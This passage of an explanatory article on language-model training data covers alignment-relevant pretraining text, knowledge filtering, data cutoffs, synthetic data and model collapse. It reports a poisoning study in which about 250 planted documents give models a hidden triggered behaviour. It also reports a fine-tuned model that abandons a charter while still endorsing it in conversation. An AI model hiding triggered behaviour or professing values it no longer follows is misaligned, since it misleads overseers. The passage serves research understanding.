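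The models assigned ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. One set of training documents described dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and another described dispatchers who minimise cost. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

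Models were also poor at following rules that appeared only in the documents. In another experiment, the fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and in one simple setting, but their results help reconcile the two companies' findings. Text about AI can influence how a model interprets its later training, but quite small amounts of later training can override that influence.

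### Removing knowledge instead of conduct

Filtering had a modest effect on the models' choices, but it can have a strong and lasting effect on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged mid-training documents and kept nearly half of them.

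The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each answer separately. They showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the removed subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, whereas a few hundred steps can undo many safeguards added in post-training. However, they could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

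A specific scientific fact is hard to work out from text on other subjects, so removing the documents that state it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. For conduct, though, a model can draw on everything it has read about people, companies and fictional characters. This may be why adding good examples changed the models' choices more than removing text about AI. Doing both helped only a little more. After post-training, the rate under the helpful-and-harmless prompt was 7.3% with both and 9.3% with good examples alone.

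### When the number of documents matters more than their share

The good and bad sets each contained roughly 7.5 million added documents about AI. Far fewer can be enough for some changes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to give all of them an unwanted behaviour that appeared only in a particular context. The effect was similar in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text, which made the planted documents a much smaller share of their data.

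The account of training as matching frequencies can explain this, provided that we count only the relevant text. Suppose that someone adds $n$ documents to $N$ ordinary ones, and that a fraction $a$ of the ordinary documents contain the same context. The added documents' share of the text with that context is

$$\frac{n}{n + aN}$$

If the context occurs nowhere else, $a$ is zero and the additions make up 100% of the relevant text, however large the collection. The model then only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. If the context occurs in 1% of 100 million ordinary documents, 250 additions make up 0.025% of the relevant text, and doubling the collection halves that share. AI is a common subject on the web, so a few hundred documents about well-behaved assistants would compete with much other material.

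*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every case. Still, a developer who checks only the large sources in a training mix can miss a few hundred documents with a consistent and unusual pattern. Ordinary tests of the finished model may also fail to reveal the pattern's effect, because the prompts rarely contain the context that triggers it.

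## The age of the data: stated and effective cutoffs

Developers also change the age of their training text. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included fresher data, and each new web crawl brings in more recent pages, a growing share of them written by AI. Developers usually describe the age of the data with a knowledge cutoff, the date at which they say the training data end. A model's knowledge of a particular source can stop earlier, at what *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls the effective cutoff.

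### Old answers without a warning

A model with old data may give an outdated answer as confidently as a current one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US standards, and nothing in it would have prompted a reader to check whether they were current. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff, so the training data could not have included the change.

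A model can also answer with old facts when it has learned the new ones. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models use the new map. On one set of undated questions about units that the reform had merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. Many of them had learned about the reform and could give the new answer if the question mentioned it. The paper suggests that models default to the old map because so much text describes it, although it did not measure the training data.

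A model that matches the frequencies in its training data can give outdated answers. If a reform moved a town to a new province, and 100 training passages place the town in the old province while 10 place it in the new one, such a model would name the new province about 9% of the time. A question that mentions the reform makes the 10 newer passages more relevant and so gives them more weight.

Software has the same problem. A new release of a library may rename a function, but years of tutorials that use the old name remain online, so a model can keep writing code that no longer works.

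### Finding the version a model knows best

Cheng and colleagues estimate effective cutoffs from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average penalty used in pretraining:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of the text's $n$ tokens. If a model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and one of them is right, its perplexity is 2. The loss of 0.611 in the earlier cat example corresponds to a perplexity of 1.84.

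The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values for each month, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average, whose wording best matches the training data, as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The results hardly changed with as few as 100 articles, and models of different sizes trained on the same data had the same effective cutoff.

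Three older model families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, provide a check on the method. All three were trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes three copies of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020, and their perplexity dipped noticeably on versions from that month. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had a snapshot from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

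Newspaper articles gave less surprising results. Perplexity on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication, began to rise with those from early 2020 for models whose web crawls ended that year. News articles usually stay as published, so the crawls contain few older versions of them.

### Why the effective cutoff falls behind

To explain the gap, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the copies in RedPajama's data were from before 2023. A web crawl collects whatever is online when it runs, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. The developers of FalconRW, another open model, excluded wikipedia.org from the training data, but the model still matched Wikipedia text from around January 2020.

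Developers tried to remove duplicates, but their programs missed many of these copies. Two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in FalconRW's data because their citation numbers differed. RedPajama's crawl data contained the same article about the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

Better deduplication can move the effective cutoff even further back. One version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies of the 2020 snapshot. The older copies in the crawls then had more influence on the model, and its effective cutoff moved back. A developer who wants a model to reflect the newest version of a source may therefore need to repeat that version in the training data.

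### Newer models and a second measurement

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the same method to newer models and compared it with a test based on grammar. They gave each model fragments such as "In 2015 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely is the current year implied by the model's use of tense. All the models in the table are base models, meaning that they have had no post-training.

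| Model | Training data end in | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| FalconRW 7B | 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, the year implied by tense was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia date. Van Adrichem and colleagues take the larger gap to mean that the Wikipedia date is a less accurate estimate of the cutoff. But Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the version of a source that a model matches best, which need not be the newest version in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B can have been trained on data from 2023 and still best match the 2019 version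 of Wikipedia.

Text seen late in training also affects the result of the tense test. For Olmo 2 1B, the implied year was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after a second stage on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data.

### A model that disputed the date

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025, as Storyboard18 reported in *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies first accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it had access to current information.

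The same assumption can affect ordinary work less visibly. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because of the 2025 date.

Putting the current date in the system prompt fixes only part of the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small Olmo 2 model to use a year given in the system prompt and tested it with 351 years. It named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5 27B, always named the right year and matched its tense to it 53.3% of the time. The test used an artificial task, completing a short fragment, so it is unclear how often the mismatch would affect a real answer.

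In *ViAdminShift*, all but four models almost always defaulted to the old map. A date after the reform helped the four exceptions: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Their rates of giving only the old answer fell from 6–70% to 0–38%.

### Fine-tuning and the age of pretraining text

A model usually does worse on text from a different period than its training data, a problem known as temporal mismatch. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) concluded that the age of the pretraining documents significantly affects a model's later behaviour, and that fine-tuning reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. A developer may have to choose between performance on new sources and on old ones, so newer data are not always better.

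The 2026 experiments on dates suggest that fine-tuning changes some behaviours much more easily than others. Van Adrichem and colleagues added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999 in a fine-tuning dataset, so that 2023 might become 2041, and trained eight models with different shifts. The year each model stated moved by almost exactly the intended amount. The year implied by the model's use of tense matched the target in only one of the eight, and mostly stayed near 2020 when the target was far from 2023.

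### Forgetting and replay

If fine-tuning is not enough, a developer can retrain the model from scratch or continue pretraining on new text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches using 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. Its main models had 3 billion weights, and each trained on a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens. The first 110 billion came from the first release, and the rest were split equally among 113 updates, one for each later release.

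The effect of temporal mismatch varied widely by subject. On documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing machine learning library, models tested on releases later than their training data had about 19% higher perplexity than a reference model trained on everything up to July 2024. On mathematics questions from the Stack Exchange forums, the difference was about 1%.

Training only on the latest crawl also made the models worse at predicting older pages, an effect called forgetting. Replay counters it by mixing older text into each update. If an update in month $t$ has $B$ tokens and a share $\alpha$ comes from the newest crawl, each earlier month supplies

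$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

tokens. Giving every month an equal share sounds fair, but by the 114th month it leaves less than 1% for new text. A fixed half for the newest month was a better compromise.

The table shows approximately how much higher, in percent, each method's perplexity was than the reference model's. The "newest" columns give results on text from about the same time as each model's latest training data.

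| Method | Total tokens | Older web pages | Newest web pages | Newest PyTorch pages | Newest NumPy pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 8.5 | −1.1 | −0.2 | 7.3 |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| The same, with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.1 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 3.9 |
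| Retraining about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Replaying data from older crawls almost eliminated forgetting on general web pages. It worsened results on PyTorch, which first appeared in 2016, because it brought back many pages from before the library existed. It improved results on NumPy, a numerical library from 1995, because much of the useful text about it is in older crawls. No single share of replayed data suits every subject, and a developer who looks only at the average over web pages would miss the worse results on PyTorch.

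Replay with a falling learning rate roughly matched the retrained models on web pages with 2.6 times less computation. This saving is relative to seven separate retrainings, which used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, so it applies to a developer who wants to keep a model up to date for a decade. The last retraining used only 220 billion tokens, and the resulting model did somewhat better than models updated with the same number of tokens. Retraining was also clearly better on NumPy.

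### What web search can repair

Web search gives a model the current date and recent facts without new training, which was enough to settle the argument with Gemini 3. But the system has to run a search first, and nothing in a question about blood lead levels shows that the rules have changed, just as nothing in an old Vietnamese address shows that it is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results.

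Search also does not change the model's weights, so anything the model writes without looking it up, such as a routine function call, still reflects the age of its training text.

### Building a dated-question probe

Anyone with access to a model can test how recent its knowledge is by asking about events from known months. *LLMLagBench* does this with 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues selected the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, rejecting any that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as the date of a scheduled holiday. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 2.

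A practitioner can add questions whose answers changed in a known month. For example, the answer to "Who is the chief executive of Disney?" changed in November 2022, when Bob Iger returned. As the Vietnamese case shows, an outdated answer does not prove that the newer fact is missing, so it helps to ask each question plainly, then with a date, and then with a mention of the change.

The prompt should allow "I don't know", and the practitioner should turn off web search. Refusals should be counted separately, because a drop in accuracy caused by more refusals may come from post-training rather than the age of the data. Models also differ in how often they guess. After the last drop in its scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%.

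Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace testing what it knows. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024, and the model's test scores fell at September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore measures a model's claims to know facts separately from its answers about them.

The next step is to average the scores by month and look for a lasting drop. A simple method tries each month $k$ as the boundary and chooses the one that minimises

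$$\sum_{m \le k}(s_m-\bar{s}_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{m>k}(s_m-\bar{s}_{\text{after}})^2$$

where $s_m$ is the average score for month $m$, and the two means are the averages on either side of the boundary. *LLMLagBench* uses an algorithm that can find several drops and adds a penalty for each one, so that it does not treat every fluctuation as a cutoff. The number of questions matters too. With 30 questions a month and a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone can move the monthly result by about 18 percentage points either way.

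The monthly averages below come from the online table that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro have a stated cutoff of January 2025, and the table lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Month of event | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| November 2024 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| December 2024 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
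| January 2025 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| February 2025 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| May 2025 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Opus 4.5 scores higher than Sonnet 4 throughout, which could mean that it remembers more. But it also answers some questions about February to May 2025, on which Sonnet 4 scores zero, and this is evidence that its training data are newer. Opus 4.5's scores decline gradually, starting months before its stated cutoff, probably because little had been written about the latest events when its data were collected. Anthropic now publishes two dates for this reason. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but describes its knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" only up to January 2025.

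A drop in a model's score can also come from the questions. Pęzik and colleagues found two drops for many models and suggest that they correspond to different stages of training. But eleven of these models, from nine companies, have their first drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all changed their data at the same point. More likely, the later questions are harder or concern events with less coverage. To check, a practitioner can put the same questions to the old version, the new version and a model whose training dates are known. If all three scores drop for questions about the same month, the questions are the likely cause. If only the new version keeps answering correctly about the next several months, it has almost certainly seen newer text.

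## Synthetic data in pretraining

Fresh web crawls bring AI-written text into the training data whether or not the developer wants it. Many developers also add such text on purpose, and some early models were trained on little else. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model whose training data contained about 27 billion tokens. Only 6 billion of these, all computer code, were not synthetic. Most of the rest was textbook-style text generated from 20,000 chosen topics, or about a million tokens per topic.

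The largest public test of this practice is by Kang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models from scratch on different mixes of web text and synthetic text. The models are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion weights and at most 200 billion training tokens, but there were enough of them to measure how the value of synthetic text changes with scale.

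### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

The first version of Mistral 7B Instruct generated all the synthetic text for the main experiments. Its rephrased pages averaged about 550 tokens, whether they were polished prose or questions and answers.

One of the paper's examples starts from a shop page for a Porsche intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine. The page gives the product name three times in a row and lists every model year separately. The polished version turns this into three readable paragraphs and keeps the specifications, but it adds a claim that the part is "an ideal choice" for owners who want better performance. In one of the nine exchanges in the question-and-answer version, the question is what the cooling area of the standard part is, and the answer is that it is 100% more than that of the standard part. Rephrasing therefore keeps most of the facts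 but can add stock phrases and occasional nonsense.

The model wrote the textbooks in two steps. It first used a web page to write an outline for a ten-chapter book aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter, about 450 tokens long, from the outline alone. A sample outline on the spring training of the Baltimore Orioles baseball team names the team's two main training fields as Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League. The second is a league, not a field, and a chapter written from this outline could easily repeat the mistake.

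For each of the three types of synthetic text, the researchers trained models on synthetic text alone, on two thirds synthetic and one third web text, and on one third synthetic and two thirds web text. They also trained models on web text alone, for a total of ten mixes. They then measured each model's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles and 14 collections of English text, including court opinions, patents, film subtitles, novels and medical papers.

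### How loss falls as the data grow

For models with 1 billion weights, Kang and colleagues describe the results with a scaling formula:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the test text and $D$ is the number of training tokens, which has to be in billions for the published coefficients to make sense. $E$ is the loss that the formula predicts for a model of this size with unlimited data. $B$ is how far the loss is above $E$ after the first billion tokens, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that gap shrinks. Ten times as much data divides the gap by $10^{\beta}$.

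The fitted values for web text are $B = 1.754$, $\beta = 0.556$ and $E = 2.827$. For the mix with one third textbooks, they are 2.066, 0.447 and 2.612. After 10 billion tokens, the formula gives

$$\frac{1.754}{10^{0.556}} + 2.827 \approx 3.31 \quad \text{(web text)}$$

$$\frac{2.066}{10^{0.447}} + 2.612 \approx 3.35 \quad \text{(one third textbooks)}$$

so web text is slightly better. After 100 billion tokens, the losses are 2.96 and 2.88, and the textbook mix is ahead. The curves cross at about 18 billion tokens, because web text starts lower and approaches its floor faster, but its floor is higher. A developer who compared the two mixes on 10 billion tokens and then trained on 100 billion would have picked the worse one.

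The table gives the same calculation for all ten mixes. Lower is better.

| Training text | Loss after 10 billion tokens | Loss after 100 billion tokens | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3.31 | 2.96 | 2.83 |
| One third polished rephrasing | 3.09 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| Two thirds polished rephrasing | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| Polished rephrasing only | 3.43 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| One third questions and answers | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.55 |
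| Two thirds questions and answers | 3.11 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.39 | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| One third textbooks | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.61 |
| Two thirds textbooks | 3.56 | 3.05 | 2.74 |
| Textbooks only | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.27 |

At 100 billion tokens, training on rephrased text alone is no better than training on web text, but a mixture of the two is clearly better than either. The mixture with one third polished text has a perplexity of about 14.8, compared with about 19.3 for web text. Training on textbooks alone is much worse than any of the other options.

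To check the formula, the researchers fitted it to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the results of runs with 200 billion. The predictions were off by 0.41% on average, or about 0.01 in loss. This error is far smaller than the gap of 0.27 between web text and the best mix, but not far smaller than the gap of 0.02 between one third and two thirds polished text, so the experiment is weak evidence about which of those two shares is better.

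### Where the five- to tenfold speed-up comes from

The study's main result is that a mix with one third rephrased text reaches the same loss as web text five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. The speedup calculated from the formula's coefficients grows with the budget. The mix with one third polished text needs about 5 billion tokens to match 10 billion tokens of web text (twice as fast), about 16.5 billion to match 100 billion (six times), and about 20 billion to match 200 billion (ten times).

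The speed-up factor keeps growing because the loss on web text alone is approaching its lower limit. After about 34 billion tokens, the mix reaches a loss of 2.83. According to the formula, a model of this size would never reach that loss on web text alone. The speed-up is then infinite, which suggests it isn't a very good summary. The difference in loss is easier to interpret and grows much more slowly, from 0.23 at 10 billion tokens to 0.27 at 100 billion.

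The floors are also the least certain part of the fit, since nobody can train on unlimited data. In Kang and colleagues' fit for models with 1 billion weights, pure textbooks have a floor 0.44 higher than that of web text. But in a second formula, which they fitted to models of all sizes, even pure textbooks have a lower floor than web text. Any claim about which mix would be best with unlimited data therefore depends heavily on which curve one fits.

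The speed-up also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running a model takes about two. Training a 1-billion-weight model on 16.5 billion tokens needs about $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and generating a third of those tokens with a 7-billion-weight model needs another $0.8 \times 10^{20}$. Training the same 1-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of web text needs $6 \times 10^{20}$. Including generation therefore cuts the saving from six times to a little over three, and including the compute the generator uses to read the source pages would reduce it further. Generation compute matters less to a developer who trains many models on the same text, or one model much larger than the generator.

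### Is 30% the right share?

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic text, and report that it settles near 30%. For text rephrased in a polished style, the best share was about 30% at every scale they tried. For text rephrased as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to about 30% in the larger ones. For synthetic textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rephrased text.

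The 30% figure is approximate because the paper lists shares of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100% for this search, with nothing between 20% and 50%. The best share for polished text probably lies in that gap, and the results for one third in the main experiment support this, but the data can't distinguish 25% from 40%.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers suggests that the best share of synthetic text depends on the amount of computation. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion weights on 23 versions of Common Crawl, including the same kinds of synthetic text. Mixing synthetic and natural text again beat using either alone. For synthetic questions and answers, their fitted coefficients put the best share at two thirds for a model with 1 billion weights and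 100 billion training tokens, and at one third for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, but it is consistent with the earlier search, in which the best share of questions and answers also fell as the runs got larger.

Larger models may also gain less from synthetic text in general. In the first study's fit, with 50 billion training tokens per model, the advantage of the one-third polished mix over web text falls from 0.28 for a model with 1 billion weights to 0.20 for one with 100 billion. The advantage of the one-third textbook mix falls from 0.07 to 0.04. The researchers tested only up to 3 billion weights, and a model with 100 billion would normally be trained on far more tokens, so these numbers suggest at most that the advantage shrinks as models grow.

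### Larger generators

A more capable model does not always produce better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights rephrase the same web pages, then trained a 1-billion-weight model on each set of results mixed with web text. Text from the 8-billion-weight generator was consistently better for training than text from the smallest one. The 70-billion-weight generator brought no further gain, and its polished rephrasing was consistently worse than that of the 8-billion-weight model.

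The researchers suggest that larger models may follow the rewriting instructions differently, vary their output less or introduce habits of style, but they did not test these explanations. The test was also small, since each model was trained on only 5 billion tokens, of which at most 20% were synthetic, and the main experiment shows that rankings at such budgets can reverse later. The result gives a developer good reason to try a smaller generator first, but it is weaker evidence that a larger one would bring no benefit in a long training run.

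Rephrasing may also benefit little from a more capable generator, because the source page supplies the content. The generator's own knowledge matters more when it writes a textbook, but the study did not compare generators for textbooks.

### Why mixtures do better

Kang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the frequencies of individual tokens. Synthetic text covers a slightly narrower range of tokens than web text, as expected if the model generating it favours common wordings. If a token is frequent in the test text but rare in the training text, the trained model gives it a low probability and has a large loss each time it appears. None of the training sets covered everything in the test text, which included some Danish and Turkish words. Mixing sources fills some of the gaps in each.

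This can only be part of the answer, because web text gave worse results than the mixtures even though its token frequencies were closest to those of the test text. The researchers measured this closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They conclude that there must be a more complex trade-off between diversity and quality, but this doesn't really explain the result.

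Another plausible factor is word order, which token frequencies ignore. The intercooler page contains ordinary words, but they come as a string of headings, menu items and years, so a model learns little from it about how one sentence leads to the next. The polished version shows how sentences connect, but it lacks the slang, arguments and odd subjects that are common in web text. This would explain why polished text alone does no better than web text.

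Some of the gain may come from learning formatting. The token for a full stop followed by a blank line is rare in this version of Common Crawl, and the model trained on it had a high loss wherever the token appeared in a test passage. As an invented example, if such a token made up 1% of the test text and synthetic data lowered its loss from 10 to 1, the average loss would fall by 0.09. The model would gain a third of the best mix's advantage from learning where paragraphs end. Kang and colleagues note that the rolling average over their passage stayed stable, but average loss doesn't show whether a gain comes from formatting or knowledge.

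### The comparison with model collapse

Some theoretical work on model collapse predicted that even 1% of synthetic text could harm a model. Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rephrased text in a single round of training, which is good evidence against the general claim. They did not test repeated rounds in which each new model trains on the previous model's output.

They interpret the poor results for textbooks as a pattern that the collapse papers predicted, but the narrow range of text is a simpler explanation, at least for the models trained only on textbooks. Those models saw no film subtitles, patents or court opinions in training, so they will predict them badly whoever wrote the textbooks. Training a model on human-written textbooks alone would show how much of the damage comes from the narrow range of text and how much from its synthetic origin, but the study has no such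 comparison. Its mix of one third textbooks also beats web text beyond about 20 billion tokens, which doesn't look much like collapse.

### What average loss conceals

Loss is a useful measure for comparing training mixes, but it is almost blind to the kind of behaviour change that users notice. In the earlier example of a phrase that spreads from 0.1% to 1.57% of documents, suppose that documents are 500 tokens long and that the test text is human. The cost of expecting the phrase too often is then

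$$\frac{1}{500}\left[0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0157} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9843}\right] \approx 0.00002$$

per token. A sixteenfold rise in a phrase adds 0.00002 to the average loss, while the study's own prediction error is about 0.01. A developer could choose the mix with the lowest loss, and choose correctly, without any sign that the new model will call everything an ideal choice. Generated text can even pass on traits that a person reading it would not notice.

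An average also hides differences between subjects. If a mix improves predictions of encyclopedia articles and medical papers but worsens those of film dialogue, the average will still improve as long as the first effect is larger. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess safety or specialised tasks, and that results on ordinary benchmarks would be worth adding.

A model can also get facts wrong and still have a low loss, because few tokens carry those facts. In a passage about a scientist's life, for example, most tokens are ordinary grammar and phrasing, and only a few give the date of birth.

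### Phi-4: reasoning and facts

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights that used synthetic data throughout its training. Earlier Phi models had mostly imitated the abilities of their "teacher" model, GPT-4, but Phi-4 substantially outperformed GPT-4 on questions about science, technology and mathematics. This fits the finding that a generator's size does not put a simple limit on the value of its text. But Abdin and colleagues also credit the order of the training data and new post-training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of synthetic pretraining text.

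According to Kang and colleagues, the Phi-4 report argues that synthetic text is especially good for reasoning when the training budget is large and adding more web text helps little. The report also acknowledges that synthetic text is less grounded in fact and may lead to more hallucination, where a model presents false statements as true.

Web pages often give a result without the working, whereas a generated textbook can include every step, and developers can generate as many worked examples as they want. A model trained on these textbooks gets far more examples of step-by-step reasoning than the web would provide. For an obscure date or place name, however, the generator can draw only on what it learned in its own training. If it learned the fact wrongly, the textbook contains the error in clear, confident prose, and the new model learns it like any other fact. Generating more chapters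 does not help, because they all draw on the same learned knowledge.

Rephrased pages avoid much of this problem because their facts come from the original page. This is another reason, besides the differences in loss, why Kang and colleagues' results are more reassuring for rephrasing than for synthetic textbooks.

### The choice of baseline

The speed-up of five to ten times is relative to unfiltered web text, which no serious developer would use today. Polished rephrasing acts partly as a filter, since it removes menus, repeated headings and broken sentences. Simple cleaning can do much of the same. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact duplicates, which cut the data by only 17%, reduced the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of about 100. Also removing near-duplicates raised the factor to about 300. Like the infinite speed-up above, these factors come from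 fitted curves and deserve some suspicion, but they suggest that the quality of the starting data matters a great deal. FineWeb-Edu's nearly tenfold saving also came from a filter, without any rewriting.

Neither study measures how much rephrasing helps when the text is already clean, which is the more relevant question for a developer. The gain could be much smaller. But rephrasing can recover information from a page that a filter would have removed, such as the specifications of the intercooler.

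The results also depend on one generator from 2023, with two rephrasing prompts and one textbook method. *BeyondWeb*, a report on a more elaborate way of producing synthetic text, concludes that naive methods bring modest improvements, while well-executed methods can bring very large ones. The company that published it sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable. A newer generator with better prompts might produce better results than those reported here, especially for textbooks.

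### Synthetic shares in current models

Recent models use more synthetic text than the 30% rule would suggest. Synthetic text made up almost half of the 17 trillion training tokens for Arcee's 2026 model Trinity, if Arcee used all the synthetic text it had prepared once. On the same assumption, rewritten web pages, the type that did best in the controlled experiments, made up about 38% of the tokens. Both shares fall between one third and two thirds, a range in which Kang and colleagues saw little difference for rephrased text, although Trinity trained on 85 times as many tokens as their longest runs. Comparing Trinity with another company's model would not isolate the effect of the synthetic text, because the two would differ in many other ways.

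The share of synthetic text in the last stages of training is probably a better guide to how a new model will write than the share overall. In Olmo 3, the synthetic sources in the mid-training mix supply about 57.5 billion tokens, only about 1% of the number used in pretraining. But the model is trained on them near the end, and in the experiments with text about AI, adding documents at that stage changed a model's choices as much as spreading eleven times as many over the whole of training.

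## Training repeatedly on model output

Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied longer chains, in which each model trains on text from the previous model. They showed that models in such a chain can degrade until their output is nonsense, and called this model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

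### Three sources of error

Errors from finite samples occur even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose each model trains on $M$ documents written by the previous one, and a fraction $q$ of documents mention some fact. The chance that a new set of documents doesn't mention it is $(1-q)^M$. When $M$ is 1,000, this is 37% for a fact mentioned in one document in 1,000, but 0.004% for a fact mentioned in one in 100. If later models train only on generated text, a lost fact can't return.

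Common content lasts longer than rare content, but it can also disappear. Its share rises and falls by chance from round to round until it reaches either zero or 100%. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of reaching 100% equals the original share, so a phrasing that starts at 10% has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing.

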